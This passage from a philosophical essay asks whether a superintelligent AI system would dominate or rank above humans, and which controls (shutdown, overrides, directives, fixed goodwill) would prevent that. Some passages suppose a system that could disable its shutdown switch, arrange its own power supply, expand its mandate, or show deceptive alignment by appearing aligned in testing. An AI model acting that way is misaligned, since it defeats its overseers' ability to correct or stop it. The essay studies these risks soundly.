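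Icardi uses Gädeke's view to defend republicanism against Kolodny, who objected that republicans treat any will at all as able to dominate and count the mere possibility of interference as domination. If domination requires structural power, most possible attackers do not dominate, and most possibilities of interference do not count. Icardi also thinks Gädeke's view covers a wrong that Kolodny's misses, which Gädeke calls systemic domination. An unemployed woman may have no boss, and so no identifiable superior, but the economy still places her below the people who do the hiring.

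Kolodny replied in 2025 that his criticisms don't apply to Gädeke's theory because it is really a theory of hierarchy. Under the theory, exposure to someone's power is objectionable only if it expresses a difference in status, which Kolodny says abandons the central republican idea. He suspects that systemic domination is the same as what he calls greater power in comparison with someone. He also asks who the dominator is supposed to be. Gädeke says that the people who sustain sexist norms do not themselves dominate women, and those who benefit from the norms may be no more able to affect the women than the white hitchhikers were to affect the Black ones.

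Kolodny's reply seems largely right, and it weakens the use of Gädeke's view to argue that the capability gap is harmless. If her theory concerns status, it implies that a mugger's victim has not become his inferior. It doesn't show that the victim isn't under his power, which is what Pettit objects to. Similarly, her theory may show that a capability gap doesn't by itself lower people's status, but it can't show that the gap leaves them free in Pettit's sense.

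### A private advantage that lasts

Unlike the system's advantage, the mugger's lasts only a few minutes, and police and passers-by can offset it. Icardi and Kolodny don't consider how the structural view would treat a machine with a permanent advantage that nothing could offset, so what follows extends that view.

Gädeke's contrast between opportunistic and robust power combines two distinctions. One is about how long an advantage lasts, and the other is about whether it rests on the agent's own resources or on social arrangements. Among human beings they usually go together. Someone who relies on strength has to sleep and will grow old, while a slaveholder's power survives his illnesses and passes to his heirs. They can still come apart:

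| | The advantage is brief | The advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| It rests on the agent's own resources | A mugger in a park | A superintelligent system |
| It rests on law or custom | A flight attendant during a flight | A slaveholder |

It is clear how the structural view applies to the mugger and the slaveholder, but not how it applies to the superintelligent system. The system's power is robust if that means it doesn't depend on lucky circumstances, but not if robust power has to come from society. The gentle giant raises the same difficulty. Most republicans think he dominates the community below his hill, but his size and strength don't come from society, so the structural view that Icardi defends seems to imply that he doesn't.

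Suppose two men live for thirty years on an island where nobody else ever lands, and one of them has the only gun. No law or custom favours the armed man, and he never mentions the gun, but the other man knows that he will always have it. It's very hard to believe that the unarmed man escapes domination merely because no society backs his companion. He has at least as much reason for caution as a slave with a kindly master, and he can't hope for help from a court.

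A defender of the structural view could say that thirty years is long enough for the two men to form a society of their own. The unarmed man might start giving way in every dispute until this became the custom, which would explain his lower status. But the gun gave him reason to give way before there was any such custom, so the structure would be a result of the armed man's power.

Slavery law gave slaveholders allies, protected them from punishment and maintained their power from year to year. A superintelligent system could get the same benefits from its ability, since it would need no allies, could evade punishment and would remain superior. But the law also classified one person as the owner and another as property, which superior ability can't do, however long it lasts. A lasting gap in ability can therefore replace social structure as a source of power over people, but not as a source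 of rank.

A long-lasting advantage isn't enough for domination either. A champion boxer may live next door to a frail man for forty years and be able to hurt him at any time, but he doesn't dominate him, because hitting him would lead to arrest and disgrace. If the police had been unwilling to act, those forty years would have been much worse for the frail man. An advantage allows domination only if nothing offsets it, and the lack of any offset matters more the longer the advantage lasts.

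Suppose that an agent dominates people if it has a lasting capacity to interfere at will in their important choices, and nothing offsets that capacity. This principle avoids most of the objection that too many cases count as domination. It excludes the large man on the empty street, the mugger and nearly all of the groups of three, while it includes the slaveholder and the man with the only gun. It also includes Gaus's general, because he had his missiles for a decade, so anyone who shares Gaus's reaction to that case will still think the principle covers too much. Pettit would think it too narrow, because he counts the mugger as dominating his victim. A superintelligent system that nobody could check would dominate people on both this principle and Pettit's view.

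The absence of Kolodny's tempering factors also suggests that a vast gap in capability would subordinate humans, since the AI system's superiority would not be brief, confined to one setting or easy to escape. But these factors only reduce an objection to a hierarchy, so their absence can't prove that a hierarchy exists.

### Armed equals

Andreas Schmidt, writing about gun control, argues that people can dominate one another even when their power is equal. Suppose two farmers live in a valley without police, and each has a rifle. Either could shoot the other from behind a wall and be sure of getting away with it. Each stays alive only because the other allows it, but neither is subordinate to the other.

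The example works only if the first shot would be safe. If the wounded man or his sons would shoot back, the danger to the attacker would reduce domination on Pettit's definition. Well-matched enemies often deter each other in this way. But equal weapons aren't enough, because it also matters whether the victim can still respond.

Gädeke would presumably not say that either farmer dominates the other, because neither has higher status. But both have good reason to be afraid, and telling them that they are equals would not make either safer or more independent. This seems a reason to doubt that a difference in status makes exposure to someone's power objectionable.

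Suppose that, in the same example, people improved their own abilities until they matched the AI system's, and that whichever side struck first could disable the other completely. Closing the capability gap would not end people's dependence on the system's restraint, though the system would also depend on theirs.

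## Whether a machine can rank above a person

The power to harm people does not by itself make something their superior. A volcano and a duke might each be able to destroy a town, and the townspeople would plan around both. Yet only the duke ranks above them, even though the volcano may be more dangerous. Whether a vastly capable AI system could be anyone's superior depends on what distinguishes the duke from the volcano, and on whether the system would have it.

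### What the duke has and the volcano lacks

One candidate is agency. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This excludes a volcano, which has no goals, but includes a tiger that hunts near a village and keeps track of its prey. Yet the villagers are hardly the tiger's inferiors, even if they carefully avoid the forest. Agency in this thin sense may be necessary for rank, but it isn't enough.

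The duke also has a will that people can try to influence. They can petition, flatter or insult him, and what he does next may depend on it. Deferring to a duke can therefore be prudent, whereas deferring to a volcano is superstition because nothing people say affects it. An AI system that understood what people said about it, and could act on it, would resemble the duke in this respect.

A being has moral standing if its interests count for its own sake. A duke and a miller have equal moral standing, and much of what is wrong with the duke's rank is that they live as though he mattered more. A volcano has no interests, so it has no moral standing. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent system would have interests.

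The duke also belongs to the townspeople's society, where custom determines who bows to whom. Van Wietmarschen's foreign knight had no place in the society of the peasants whose crops he burned, so he didn't outrank them. A superintelligent system might also have no place in human society unless people gave it one.

An AI system far more capable than people would surely be an agent, and it could probably respond to them, but it might lack moral standing and membership. A machine could rank above a person if rank requires only an agent with a responsive will. If rank requires more, the answer depends largely on the kind of machine. Kolodny holds that no machine can be a person's superior.

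### The restriction to natural individuals

In his 2025 reply to critics, Kolodny writes that "only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other", but says only that this seems plausible in itself. He offers more of a reason in an undated draft, *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* Relations of inferiority put one party above another, and he doubts that a person and some other sort of entity belong on the same scale. He asks what it would mean to have equal, inferior or superior status with Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble, and thinks the question involves a category mistake. He excludes forces of nature on the same ground.

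It follows that an AI system could not be anyone's superior, however capable it was. If people direct the system, any complaint about ranking below somebody has to be against those people. If nobody directs it, which is the most natural way to understand the bare case, nobody has this complaint, though people might have others. According to Pettit, Kolodny accepts that "being subject to alien power" may be objectionable but finds subordination to another person more clearly so.

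Taken literally, the restriction to natural persons implies that a country could abolish the hierarchy between rulers and ruled by handing the whole government to a machine that no person controlled. Kolodny thinks that a complaint about an official's power grows weaker the closer the situation comes to not being subject to another natural person at all. It comes closer if the official's power serves reasons that anyone would have, such as the public interest, at least as well as any alternative would, and if the official uses no more discretion than those reasons require. A human official who meets both conditions still only approximates the absence of a human superior, whereas a government run by such a machine would have no human superior in it.

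In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend a related but more modest claim. Police in the United States may search people on "reasonable suspicion", and because the standard is vague, courts often defer to the officer. So even under good laws, a person on the street depends on the officer's will. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system has no will or moods and leaves no room for discretion, so nobody has to humour it. They think replacing officials with such systems would reduce domination without adding any new social hierarchy.

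The reasons Sparks and Jayaram give fit a traffic camera much better than a superintelligent system. The camera applies a rule that someone else wrote. A system able to outwit every government would have more latitude than any police officer, and it might well respond to how people treated it. Their reasons would then no longer apply, so if the system still outranked nobody, that would have to be because of the kind of thing it was.

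### Corporations, aliens and conscious machines

The restriction seems right for some entities and arbitrary for others.

| | Is it an agent? | Do its interests matter for its own sake? | Is it a natural individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | No | No | No |
| Corporation or state | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Intelligent alien | Yes | Yes | Only if "natural" doesn't mean "human" |
| Conscious machine | Yes | Plausibly | No |
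| Superintelligent system without consciousness | Yes | Probably not | No |

A corporation can dismiss a worker and a state can imprison him, but it sounds odd to call him the inferior of either. We lose nothing by avoiding the phrase, because there are always people he can complain about instead. In a note to *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, Kolodny considers a family that owns a slave collectively. The slave isn't the inferior of the family as a body, but he may be the inferior of each member, because of the power each has by belonging to it.

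Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, takes the same approach to states. Branford asks who the other party is in a refused migrant's unequal relationship. The officers at the desk vary from case to case. The border system can't respect the migrant's moral standing, and it has no moral standing of its own for the migrant to recognise. Branford finds similar difficulties with the state, and settles on the citizens for whom the state acts and who could demand reform. A chain of officials and procedures connects them to the migrant.

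Under the restriction, a worker can't complain about Procter and Gamble's rank but can still complain about a manager's, because institutions have people in them. A system that nobody directs has no people in it, so the restriction leaves people with nobody's rank to complain about. That doesn't prove the restriction wrong, but its plausibility for corporations is poor evidence that it holds for autonomous machines.

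An intelligent alien is a harder case for Kolodny. Suppose one settles on Earth, makes friends, and after ten years has most of a province serving her. People there would easily understand the claim that she had set herself above them. She is an individual with a life of her own, so the comparison with Indonesia doesn't apply to her. If "natural" excludes her because she isn't human, it draws the line by species, which the argument about category mistakes doesn't support.

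Suppose that a conscious machine has the alien's mind, memories and friendships, and differs only in that engineers made it. It is hard to see why that difference should decide whether the people who wait on it are its inferiors. A better reason to doubt that a machine can rank above a person is that it may not be an individual in the ordinary way. Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, imagines a "fission-fusion monster" that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, wholly or partly. Kolodny requires that one party be identifiable as the higher one, but it may be unclear whether the monster is one party, a hundred or something in between. A large cluster of overlapping minds might be more like a corporation than a person of high rank.

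### Whether to widen the restriction

The strongest reason to let any agent count as a superior is that people might behave towards a machine as they would towards a master. Suppose a warehouse worker gets his shifts by text message from a manager he has never met. He answers politely at midnight, never refuses an extra hour and thanks the manager for days off. Then he learns that the manager is a program. On Kolodny's view, the manager was never his superior, even though he behaved servilely throughout and had good reason to.

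The news might make him feel less humiliated, though, since no other person had been ordering him about. It might also make him feel more humiliated, because the company hadn't thought him worth a human manager's time. Branford suggests that customers resent talking to a company's chatbot for roughly this reason. But they direct that resentment at the company, as Kolodny would.

One of Kolodny's own examples is a stronger challenge to the restriction. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, a boss may hand out up to four hours of overtime, and business considerations don't favour any particular allocation. He gives two hours to one worker and none to another with an equal claim. Kolodny thinks the second worker has a complaint beyond missing the money, because he would have had less to object to if nobody had received overtime. Kolodny explains this further complaint by the claim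 against inferiority.

If a coin toss had decided the matter, the second worker would just have been unlucky. But if a program decided against him because it had developed a liking for his colleague, he seems to have the same complaint as before. So either people can be a machine's inferiors, or the complaint about favouritism was never about inferiority. Kolodny could answer that the worker should blame the employer for letting a program favour his colleague, which is a good answer as long as there is an employer.

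However, widening the category to every agent would make it far too broad, placing villagers beneath a tiger and shoppers beneath a supermarket chain. Rank may also require two parties who could live as equals. A slave's complaint about his master is partly that they could and should have done so. Branford argues that nobody can live on equal terms with current AI systems, because equals recognise each other's claims and answer to each other for what they do. According to Branford, these systems have no grasp of the moral world in which people make such claims, and no coherent self or continuous history.

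In *The Uncertain Future Of Human Equality*, Dienstag draws on Aristotle and Rousseau to reach a similar view. He writes that equality comes from taking part in relationships such as friendship and citizenship, which nobody can enter alone or force on anyone else. A machine that throws balls into the air isn't playing catch, because it doesn't share the players' motives. It is odd for a person to complain about not being a machine's equal if the two could never have been equals.

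Both arguments rest on what machines lack so far, so neither shows that a machine could never rank above a person. Dienstag allows that a real artificial intelligence may appear one day, and says the test will be whether people can be "genuinely persuaded to form a transparent relationship with it". Branford thinks an AI system could join the moral community only if it had something equivalent to human moral sensitivities, which nobody yet knows how to build. Engineers can supply some of the other missing features, such as a record of past dealings, without knowing how to build those sensitivities.

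The most defensible version of the restriction therefore drops the word "natural". A being can rank above a person only if it is an individual that could have lived with that person as an equal. This admits the duke, the alien and some conscious machines, and excludes the volcano, the tiger and Procter and Gamble. Under this version, a machine's capability does not affect whether it can be a superior. A conscious machine of ordinary ability would be eligible. A system that could redirect the world's trade would not be if it had no interests and no sense of anyone's claims.

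### The agency dilemma

A system that outranks nobody may still dominate people, because on Pettit's account any agent can, including a company or a state, though nothing else can. Sparrow points out that this creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to make a superintelligence safe by fixing its desires.

Sparrow argues that people could be free alongside such a system only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. But he finds it unclear whether something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent, or "genuinely" intelligent. If the system can come to want to harm people, it is an agent and they are at its mercy, but if it can't, it may not be an agent, and its builders may not have made the friendly superintelligent agent they intended.

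The second possibility seems to offer a solution for people who worry about domination. As Sparks and Jayaram point out, republicans think that a capitalist economy can put pressure on people's choices without dominating them, because an economy isn't an agent. Likewise, a machine with fixed desires might be immensely powerful but, like the volcano, not be anyone's master. Sparrow draws a less reassuring conclusion, that an AI system's freedom is in tension with people's freedom. He also doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence's desires in this way.

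In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that being unable to form some desires doesn't stop anyone from being an agent. Most people can't form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, whether because of biology or upbringing, yet they are still agents. Luck admits that Sparrow may have a much larger set of forbidden desires in mind, so he adds a more extreme example. A perfectly good and perfectly free God could not have any immoral or irrational desires, yet philosophers of religion do not usually conclude that God isn't an agent.

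The example of torture is more persuasive than the example of God. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, in which God's goodness follows from God's own knowledge and freedom. An engineer, however, would install the machine's goodwill from outside, so someone who thinks agents must be the source of their own limits could accept the example of God and still doubt the machine. But nobody chooses the upbringing that made torture unthinkable to them, so that limit also comes from outside, as the machine's would.

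Pettit's definition supports Luck as well. It requires that a system can achieve its goals reliably in varied circumstances, but not that it can adopt other goals. Pettit counts his lifeguards, with their set responses, as a collective agent. He says they would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. A superintelligence with permanently friendly desires would be far more flexible than the lifeguards. Some of the automated systems that Sparks and Jayaram say have no will might also be agents by this definition, at least if they pursue a goal and adjust to what they detect.

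Given Luck's reply, a machine's builders can't rule out domination merely by arguing that the machine is too limited to be an agent. The reply leaves open whether fixed goodwill could be a safeguard for some other reason.

### Merit, regard and superhuman standing

A hierarchy can also be based on how much respect each member receives. People might lose both prizes and respect to a machine that was better than them at everything, even if it never asked for respect.

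When a better pianist moves to town, the old favourite loses some of her applause, but her neighbours still greet her, the court still hears her testimony and the hospital doesn't move her down the waiting list. On Kolodny's account, losing applause doesn't make her anyone's inferior, because applause follows merit. Similarly, if people admired a machine's proofs more than any mathematician's, they would be judging correctly that the mathematicians were worse at proofs. But a clinic would wrong its patients if it stopped asking what they wanted because a machine could predict their answers, since a patient's claim to be heard doesn't depend on her being the best predictor of what she'll say.

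Past practice gives some reason to think that people can separate capability from rank. Dienstag observes that societies give rights to people who can't grasp the rules of chess and deny them to computers that beat the champions. But he also stresses that, for most of history, powerful people saw no need to extend rights to every human being. He calls human equality "an incomplete political achievement", and people can undo such achievements. If employers and officials came to value people mainly for their usefulness, a machine that made most people useless could deprive them of rights as well as admiration.

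The opposite danger is giving machines too much regard. A city short of electricity might cut off homes before an AI system. If the system has no interests, the city has misjudged who needs the power. If it does, the question is how much those interests count, and whether they could count for more than a person's.

Schwitzgebel considers three ways a machine might rank above a person. First, it could have much more of whatever gives people moral standing. Utilitarians ground standing in the capacity for pleasure and pain, Kantians in rationality, and others in the capacity to flourish through friendship, work and play, and a machine could exceed people in all of these. Second, it could have a further property that gives it a higher kind of standing and that people can't conceive of, much as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Third, it could be impossible to count, like the "fission-fusion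 monster", which can split and merge. In a town of sixty people, a machine that split into a hundred copies on the morning of an election could outvote everybody else, and "one person, one vote" would not settle whether it should have one vote or a hundred.

Schwitzgebel thinks egalitarian beliefs block the simplest form of the first argument. People who feel joy and misery more intensely don't deserve more consideration than people of even temper, nor do more rational people deserve more than less rational ones. The natural explanation is that everyone above some threshold has full standing, no matter how far above it they are. A superhuman machine would then have the same standing as a person. For the argument to overcome this objection, the machine would need to have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference became one of kind, or its interests would have to weigh more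 in practice despite its equal formal status, as a human's interests often outweigh a mouse's for utilitarians.

The argument from an inconceivable property is harder to refute, because someone who thinks that standing has several sources can't be sure that humans have all of them. But it gives no reason to rank any actual machine above a person, because nobody could have evidence that a particular machine had the property. One reader objected under the essay that some religious traditions ground human dignity in an act of creation and not in any capacity, which would make grading by capacity a mistake. That reply will persuade only people who share the belief, whereas the threshold reply needs no religious premise.

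Even if a machine did have superhuman standing, this wouldn't by itself give people a complaint on Kolodny's account. He objects only to unmerited disparities, and giving more weight to interests that really matter more would be merited. If the machine's standing were no higher than a person's, treating it as higher would be unmerited, but the fault would lie with the people who treated it that way, so in neither case would the gap in ability alone give people a complaint.

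### What people say about authority over machines

Whether people would give machines higher regard is partly an empirical question. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed a gender-representative sample of 432 US adults. Participants imagined a world ten years ahead that included AI agents and considered seven relationships: fellow workers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. In some experimental conditions both parties were human, and in others one was a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each party should follow norms of care, hierarchy, transaction (fair exchange) and mating.

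In nearly every relationship, participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human had the junior role. They thought a student, for instance, should have the same authority as an AI teacher. They also resisted norms of care and romance between humans and machines.

Participants accepted some parallels between the two conditions. Reinecke and colleagues compared the answers using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. It was only 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which people thought equally out of place whether or not the teacher was human, and 0.15 for norms of exchange between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant.

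Participants in the survey wouldn't put even a superintelligent AI in charge of a student, which counts against the idea that people would automatically look up to a more able machine. If hierarchies consist of shared norms, as van Wietmarschen thinks, Americans don't seem to start out with norms that place such machines above them.

However, participants said how people and machines ought to behave in an imagined future, which is weak evidence of how they would behave if a real system could disable their hospital. Adam Smith observed that people are eager to serve the powerful, but many of those people would presumably have denied that they ought to. The result also concerns authority, and a person can be subject to a power that he thinks nobody should have.

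### The people who control the machine

Nobody ranks below a volcano, but a whole town can rank below a priest who convinces people that he alone can calm it. The people who control an AI system could be in a similar position to the priest, except that their power over the system would be real.

Suppose that five directors, who need not be more able than anyone else, control what a superintelligent system does. Through it, they can affect almost everyone's options, and nobody outside the boardroom can do the same to them. Each director is a natural individual, so the restriction to natural individuals allows us to call them superiors. If they can act only by a joint vote, they are like the family that owned a slave collectively, and people may still be the inferiors of each of them. The wider the gap between the system and ordinary people, the more the directors can do to everyone else. They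 would have this power for as long as they could change the system's instructions, even if it left everyone alone, as it does in the bare case.

This kind of hierarchy can arise before superintelligence. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising already give company executives unaccountable power. In one example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements on other devices could spoil the surprise. This is a slight loss of freedom, and people also plan around many things that no one would call domination. Hamilton's political argument is stronger. Executives and foreign parties can use the platforms to influence elections, and national regulators struggle to stop them because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly. Hamilton relies on conceptual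 argument and doesn't measure how much influence the executives have.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that a machine can carry out its owners' will. When a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, the bankers still have the power, and exercise it through the algorithm, if the criteria serve them and customers can't contest the decision. They think a public system could avoid this if citizens' representatives introduced it, citizens could challenge its decisions, and it used only factors that everyone could accept. Few privately owned systems would meet these conditions.

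Branford agrees with Sparks and Jayaram that a machine can't be a party to a relationship of equals or unequals, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. Sparks and Jayaram think that taking the human official away removes a possible superior, while Branford thinks it can hide the real superiors. A feudal lord could let the weather or a roll of the dice decide what happened to his serfs, and then deny that he had any relationship with them to answer for, but he would still have chosen that method. A state that installs an AI system at its border likewise imposes that choice on migrants, who had no say in it, and the system's appearance of objectivity obscures the people behind it.

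Branford's argument is more convincing wherever somebody can still switch the system off, retrain it or replace it, since the lord remains a lord as long as he can take back the dice. It also shows how Kolodny's restriction could be abused, because the directors may want people to say that the machine is nobody's superior, even though that may be true.

The directors outrank everyone else only while the system follows their instructions. If it stopped following them, they would lose that power and depend on its restraint as much as the people they used to command.

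## Which controls would remove the subordination

A judge can send a man to prison, but few people would call him her inferior for that reason alone. Kolodny would say that tempering factors make her power over him less objectionable. According to Valliere, Kolodny thinks these factors can add up until no complaint remains. If people could build enough of them into their relations with an AI system, they would not be subordinate to it even if it were vastly more capable than they are.

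Kolodny would apply the factors only to the people who control a system, because he denies that a machine can be anyone's superior. We have to set that restriction aside to apply them to the bare case, where nobody controls the system.

### Limits on the disparity

Kolodny's six primary factors all limit a disparity. One is that the disparity is episodic, meaning that it arises by accident or in isolation. A stranger with the only jump leads in a car park has power over a driver with a flat battery, but only for ten minutes. The AI system's advantage would last much longer. Even running a system for only an afternoon might not prevent subordination, because Kolodny thinks brevity isn't enough when the disparity is extreme, for instance when one party could kill the other.

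Other disparities exist only in certain places or roles. A headteacher's authority, for example, ends at the school gate. The system in the bare case can reach any network, so its power has no such boundary. Engineers could create one by connecting a system only to a laboratory's own computers.

Power can also be limited in what it covers, especially if its holder may decide only how people pursue their own ends. A traffic authority decides which side of the road people drive on, but not where they go. Valliere objects that whoever controls the means can often decide the ends too, and closing the only bridge to a town would certainly do that. The system in the bare case does nothing to people, but its inaction doesn't limit its power, just as a slave is still a slave when the master gives no orders.

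People can escape a disparity if they can leave easily and without ending up in an equivalent one. Kolodny cites Marx's point that a worker can leave an employer but not the class of employers. Similarly, a person could refuse to use the AI system, but its abilities would still reach her wherever she went. If she moved to a country with its own superintelligent system, she would face an equivalent disparity with that system.

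Kolodny's fifth factor is "downward equalization", in which a higher body regulates the disparity and the same inequality doesn't recur there. For example, a landlord and a tenant have equal standing before a tribunal. The tribunal can help the tenant only because the landlord can't defy it. In the bare case, no human tribunal could regulate the AI system if the system resisted.

Finally, two parties may be equals in some other recognised relationship. A private has to obey his sergeant, but as citizens they have the same vote and can sue each other. Kolodny treats citizenship as a person's most fundamental standing because the state has final power over all the other relationships in its territory. An AI system could also be given one vote, but if it could overpower the state, this equality would protect people only for as long as the system chose to respect it.

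Limits on context and content look the most promising of the six, because people could impose them without making the system less capable. But both fail if the system can remove them.

### Offices and discretion

Some disparities, such as a government's power over its citizens, are too useful to shrink in these ways. For these, Kolodny lists eight secondary factors, which mostly concern offices. An office is a position whose holder can make decisions for others through set procedures.

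The first control requires an office to serve the public interest, or other reasons that anyone would have, better than any alternative without a similar disparity. This requirement would be hard for a superintelligent system to meet. Even if it cured diseases, people would have to ask whether a narrow medical program with no power over governments could cure them just as well.

Flanigan argues in *Social Equality and the Stateless Society* that if people could live without a state, their influence over it could not justify their subservience to it. Flanigan thinks living without a state is not feasible. But people already live without a superintelligent system, so the argument is stronger against such a system than against the state.

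Least discretion requires officials to use no more power than their task needs. A tax inspector, for example, may open a shopkeeper's accounts but not his personal letters. The system in the bare case meets this requirement because it uses no power over anyone. But Valliere takes the requirement to mean that officials should also have no more power than they need, and the system falls far short of that.

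If people gave the system a job, its mandate would probably grow. Rost describes three ways this could happen. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency and receive approval afterwards. Or its original problem might have no clear boundary, as when a mandate over food supply extends to water, transport and trade. The first and third could happen even if the system never sought more power.

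The system in the bare case easily satisfies several other secondary factors. Nobody has to answer to it, and it treats everybody alike by ignoring them all. These factors regulate the use of power, so an agent that never uses its power can satisfy them without any change in its relation to others. However, the system doesn't have to answer to anyone, and Kolodny wants power to be accountable to the people subject to it.

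Equal influence, which looks more demanding, requires that everyone subject to a power have as much opportunity as anyone else for "informed, autonomous influence" over its exercise, as Sharp quotes the book. This condition is met even if nobody has any influence over the system, because everyone's influence is then equal. Sharp raises a similar worry about people who do have some influence. Letting a slave and a million others vote on their next master would do little to lessen his servitude. Sharp replies on Kolodny's behalf that equal influence works only together with other conditions, including regular elections and a public that really is at the top of the chain of command.

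The control must also be "autonomous", so Kolodny allows representatives to change voters' minds by rational argument, but not by deception or manipulation. A system far better at persuasion than any politician could win every vote about itself, and the voters might be unable to tell whether it had deceived or manipulated them.

### Choosing, overruling and directing

Citizens don't have to rank below officials who have more power than they do, because citizens can control the officials. Kolodny holds that if one body controls how another uses its power over a person, that person is subordinate to the controlling body. If that body is the people as a whole, and each citizen has an equal say in it, nobody is subordinate to the officials.

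Wilson says this popular control requires that the people be able to decide who holds office, constrain or overrule officials' decisions, and give officials directives that they in fact follow. He thinks this would call for short terms of office and strong expectations that officials carry out their mandates, though it remains unclear how much control of each kind is enough.

When voters dismiss a minister, she is left with about as much power as her neighbours. A superintelligent system would keep all its abilities after losing a post, and in the bare case it has no post. The equivalent control would be deciding whether the system runs at all. People have full control over this before anybody builds the system, because no gap in capability exists yet. A parliament can refuse permission for a data centre however capable the machine inside would have been. But once the system is running, that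 earlier decision gives people no control, and they would be like the subjects of an elected absolute monarch, whom Sharp doesn't consider the monarch's social equals. To avoid this, they would also need to be able to shut the system down.

Overruling a decision is harder. The system in the bare case makes no decisions on anyone's behalf, so people would have to overrule a decision to interfere with them, and they would have to notice it in time. Rost adds that using an override must not require greater abilities than the overriding body has. This counts against a safeguard that works only if engineers can follow the system's reasoning, and in favour of something as crude as cutting the electricity, though that works only if the system can't arrange another supply.

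People direct an AI system only if its conduct would change when their instructions changed. Directives seem at first to survive a vast gap in capability better than other controls, because a more able system would be better at carrying them out and Kolodny's condition is that officials in fact follow them. In the bare case, however, the system would leave everybody alone whether or not people told it to, so giving that instruction wouldn't amount to directing it.

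Kolodny's reply to his critics suggests a looser standard. If voters chose a representative because they trusted her independent judgement, she might be doing the people's will by following it. He calls this "highly unrealistic" for human politicians, since voters usually have some idea of what a candidate favours. The idea might be more realistic for an AI system that people trusted because it knew more than they did. But the representative faces another election, whereas a system from which people couldn't withdraw their trust might still be acting on a choice their grandparents made.

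An AI system that was willing to follow human directions could do so however much more capable than humans it was. If it were unwilling, humans could shut it down or overrule it only with a control that still worked despite the gap in capability.

### Social equality without equal control

Not everyone thinks that people need an equal share of control to be equals. According to Sharp, Kolodny himself now leaves open whether other tempering factors could be enough without democracy. Cox (2022) goes further in *Democracy and Social Equality*, arguing that democracy and social equality are only causally connected, so a society could have either without the other.

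In Cox's main example, citizens vote on machines with a fault that nobody knows about. The machines count a vote once if the voter's name begins with A to M, and twice if it begins with N to Z. The fault never changes a result. Half the citizens have more power over decisions that bind everybody, but Cox thinks they still relate to the other half as equals.

Kolodny had already qualified his view in a 2014 article. Greater power makes someone a superior, he wrote, only if that person isn't "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using it, with that restraint understood as something others are entitled to. Voters who don't know about their extra votes might well have this disposition. So Cox adds a devious programmer who privately tells each favoured voter about the fault. These voters keep voting, mostly out of indifference. None of them knows who the others are, and anyone who boasted would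 end the scheme. Cox still finds no social inequality in this case.

In a last version, everyone believes that some citizens' votes count double, and those citizens enjoy the deference this brings, but the programmer has secretly made all votes equal. Cox thinks that social equality would be no worse off if the votes really were unequal. On this view, unequal power is bad for social equality because people can use it to extract deference from others, and they can do this as long as everyone believes they have the power.

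Much depends on the assumption that the fault never changes a result. If there are 500 voters in each half, and 400 of the first half and 150 of the second support a proposal, it should pass by 550 votes to 450, but the faulty machines would defeat it by 800 to 700. People in the first half could then fairly complain, even if nobody had ever bowed to anyone. But the bare case rests on a similar assumption, that the system's greater power has never changed what happens to anybody.

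Cox's argument therefore supports the view that people could be the system's equals without controlling it, so long as nobody deferred to it. Two differences weaken this support. The system's power isn't a secret, so people would probably start deferring without being asked. The system is also a single agent that knows what it can do, which makes it more like another of Cox's examples, a secret society whose members rig the votes together. Cox objects to their deliberate control, but not as a failure of social equality, because it would be just as bad if they ruled from abroad.

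### Goodwill and outside checks

Engineers might try to make a system safe by giving it unchanging goodwill towards people or by giving people a means of stopping it. Both approaches might produce the same peaceful behaviour.

Kolodny's 2014 article offers some support for the view that goodwill could remove the subordination. He wrote that social equality requires natural power to "be regulated by the right dispositions", and not every kindly disposition qualifies. A master who spares his slave out of affection isn't treating the slave as entitled to freedom. Similarly, a system that left people alone because it had no use for them would have the wrong disposition. If it did so because it recognised their claim to be left alone, it might have the right one, and on this account people might not be its inferiors even though they had no way to stop it.

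Republican political theorists accept only an outside check, because they don't count an agent's own goodwill as control. Suppose a friendly system concluded that everyone in a valley should move because of the risk of floods. Villagers who had only its goodwill to rely on could try to persuade it to let them stay, but they would need a check to be able to refuse.

Fixing the system's motives could even make things worse for the villagers. Sparrow points out that its fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own. His example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine built to make paperclips that uses people as raw material. A less extreme system might be permanently committed to keeping people healthy and never accept that some of them would rather risk their health to climb mountains. Such a mistake would be harder to correct if the builders had fixed the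 system's goodwill more firmly.

People would also struggle to know whether the system had goodwill. Rost cites research on "deceptive alignment", in which a system appears to share its developers' goals during testing but pursues other goals once it is in use. An effective outside check would protect people from such a system too.

The republican position is hardest to defend when a system could overcome its constraints but never would. Suppose one system could disable its shutdown switch but is certain never to do so, while another has no way to disable its switch. Both stop whenever people press the switch, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them. Republicans would say that people control only the second system, because the first system's switch works only with that system's consent, which leaves people dependent on its goodwill.

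One could object that many familiar checks also depend on consent. Courts have no soldiers, and a general could ignore a judge's order, but it would be odd to call everyone in a law-abiding country the general's slave. A republican can answer that the general needs officers who will obey him and risks prison if they don't. The court relies on the goodwill of many people besides the general, whereas people would rely on the AI system's goodwill alone. This is a good answer, but it makes control depend on how many separate agents would have to turn against people at once.

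If people could be certain that the first system would never disable its switch, they would lose nothing in practice by living with it instead of the second. But nobody is likely to be that certain about a mind far more capable than their own, so people who care only about safety have a good reason to want an outside check as well.

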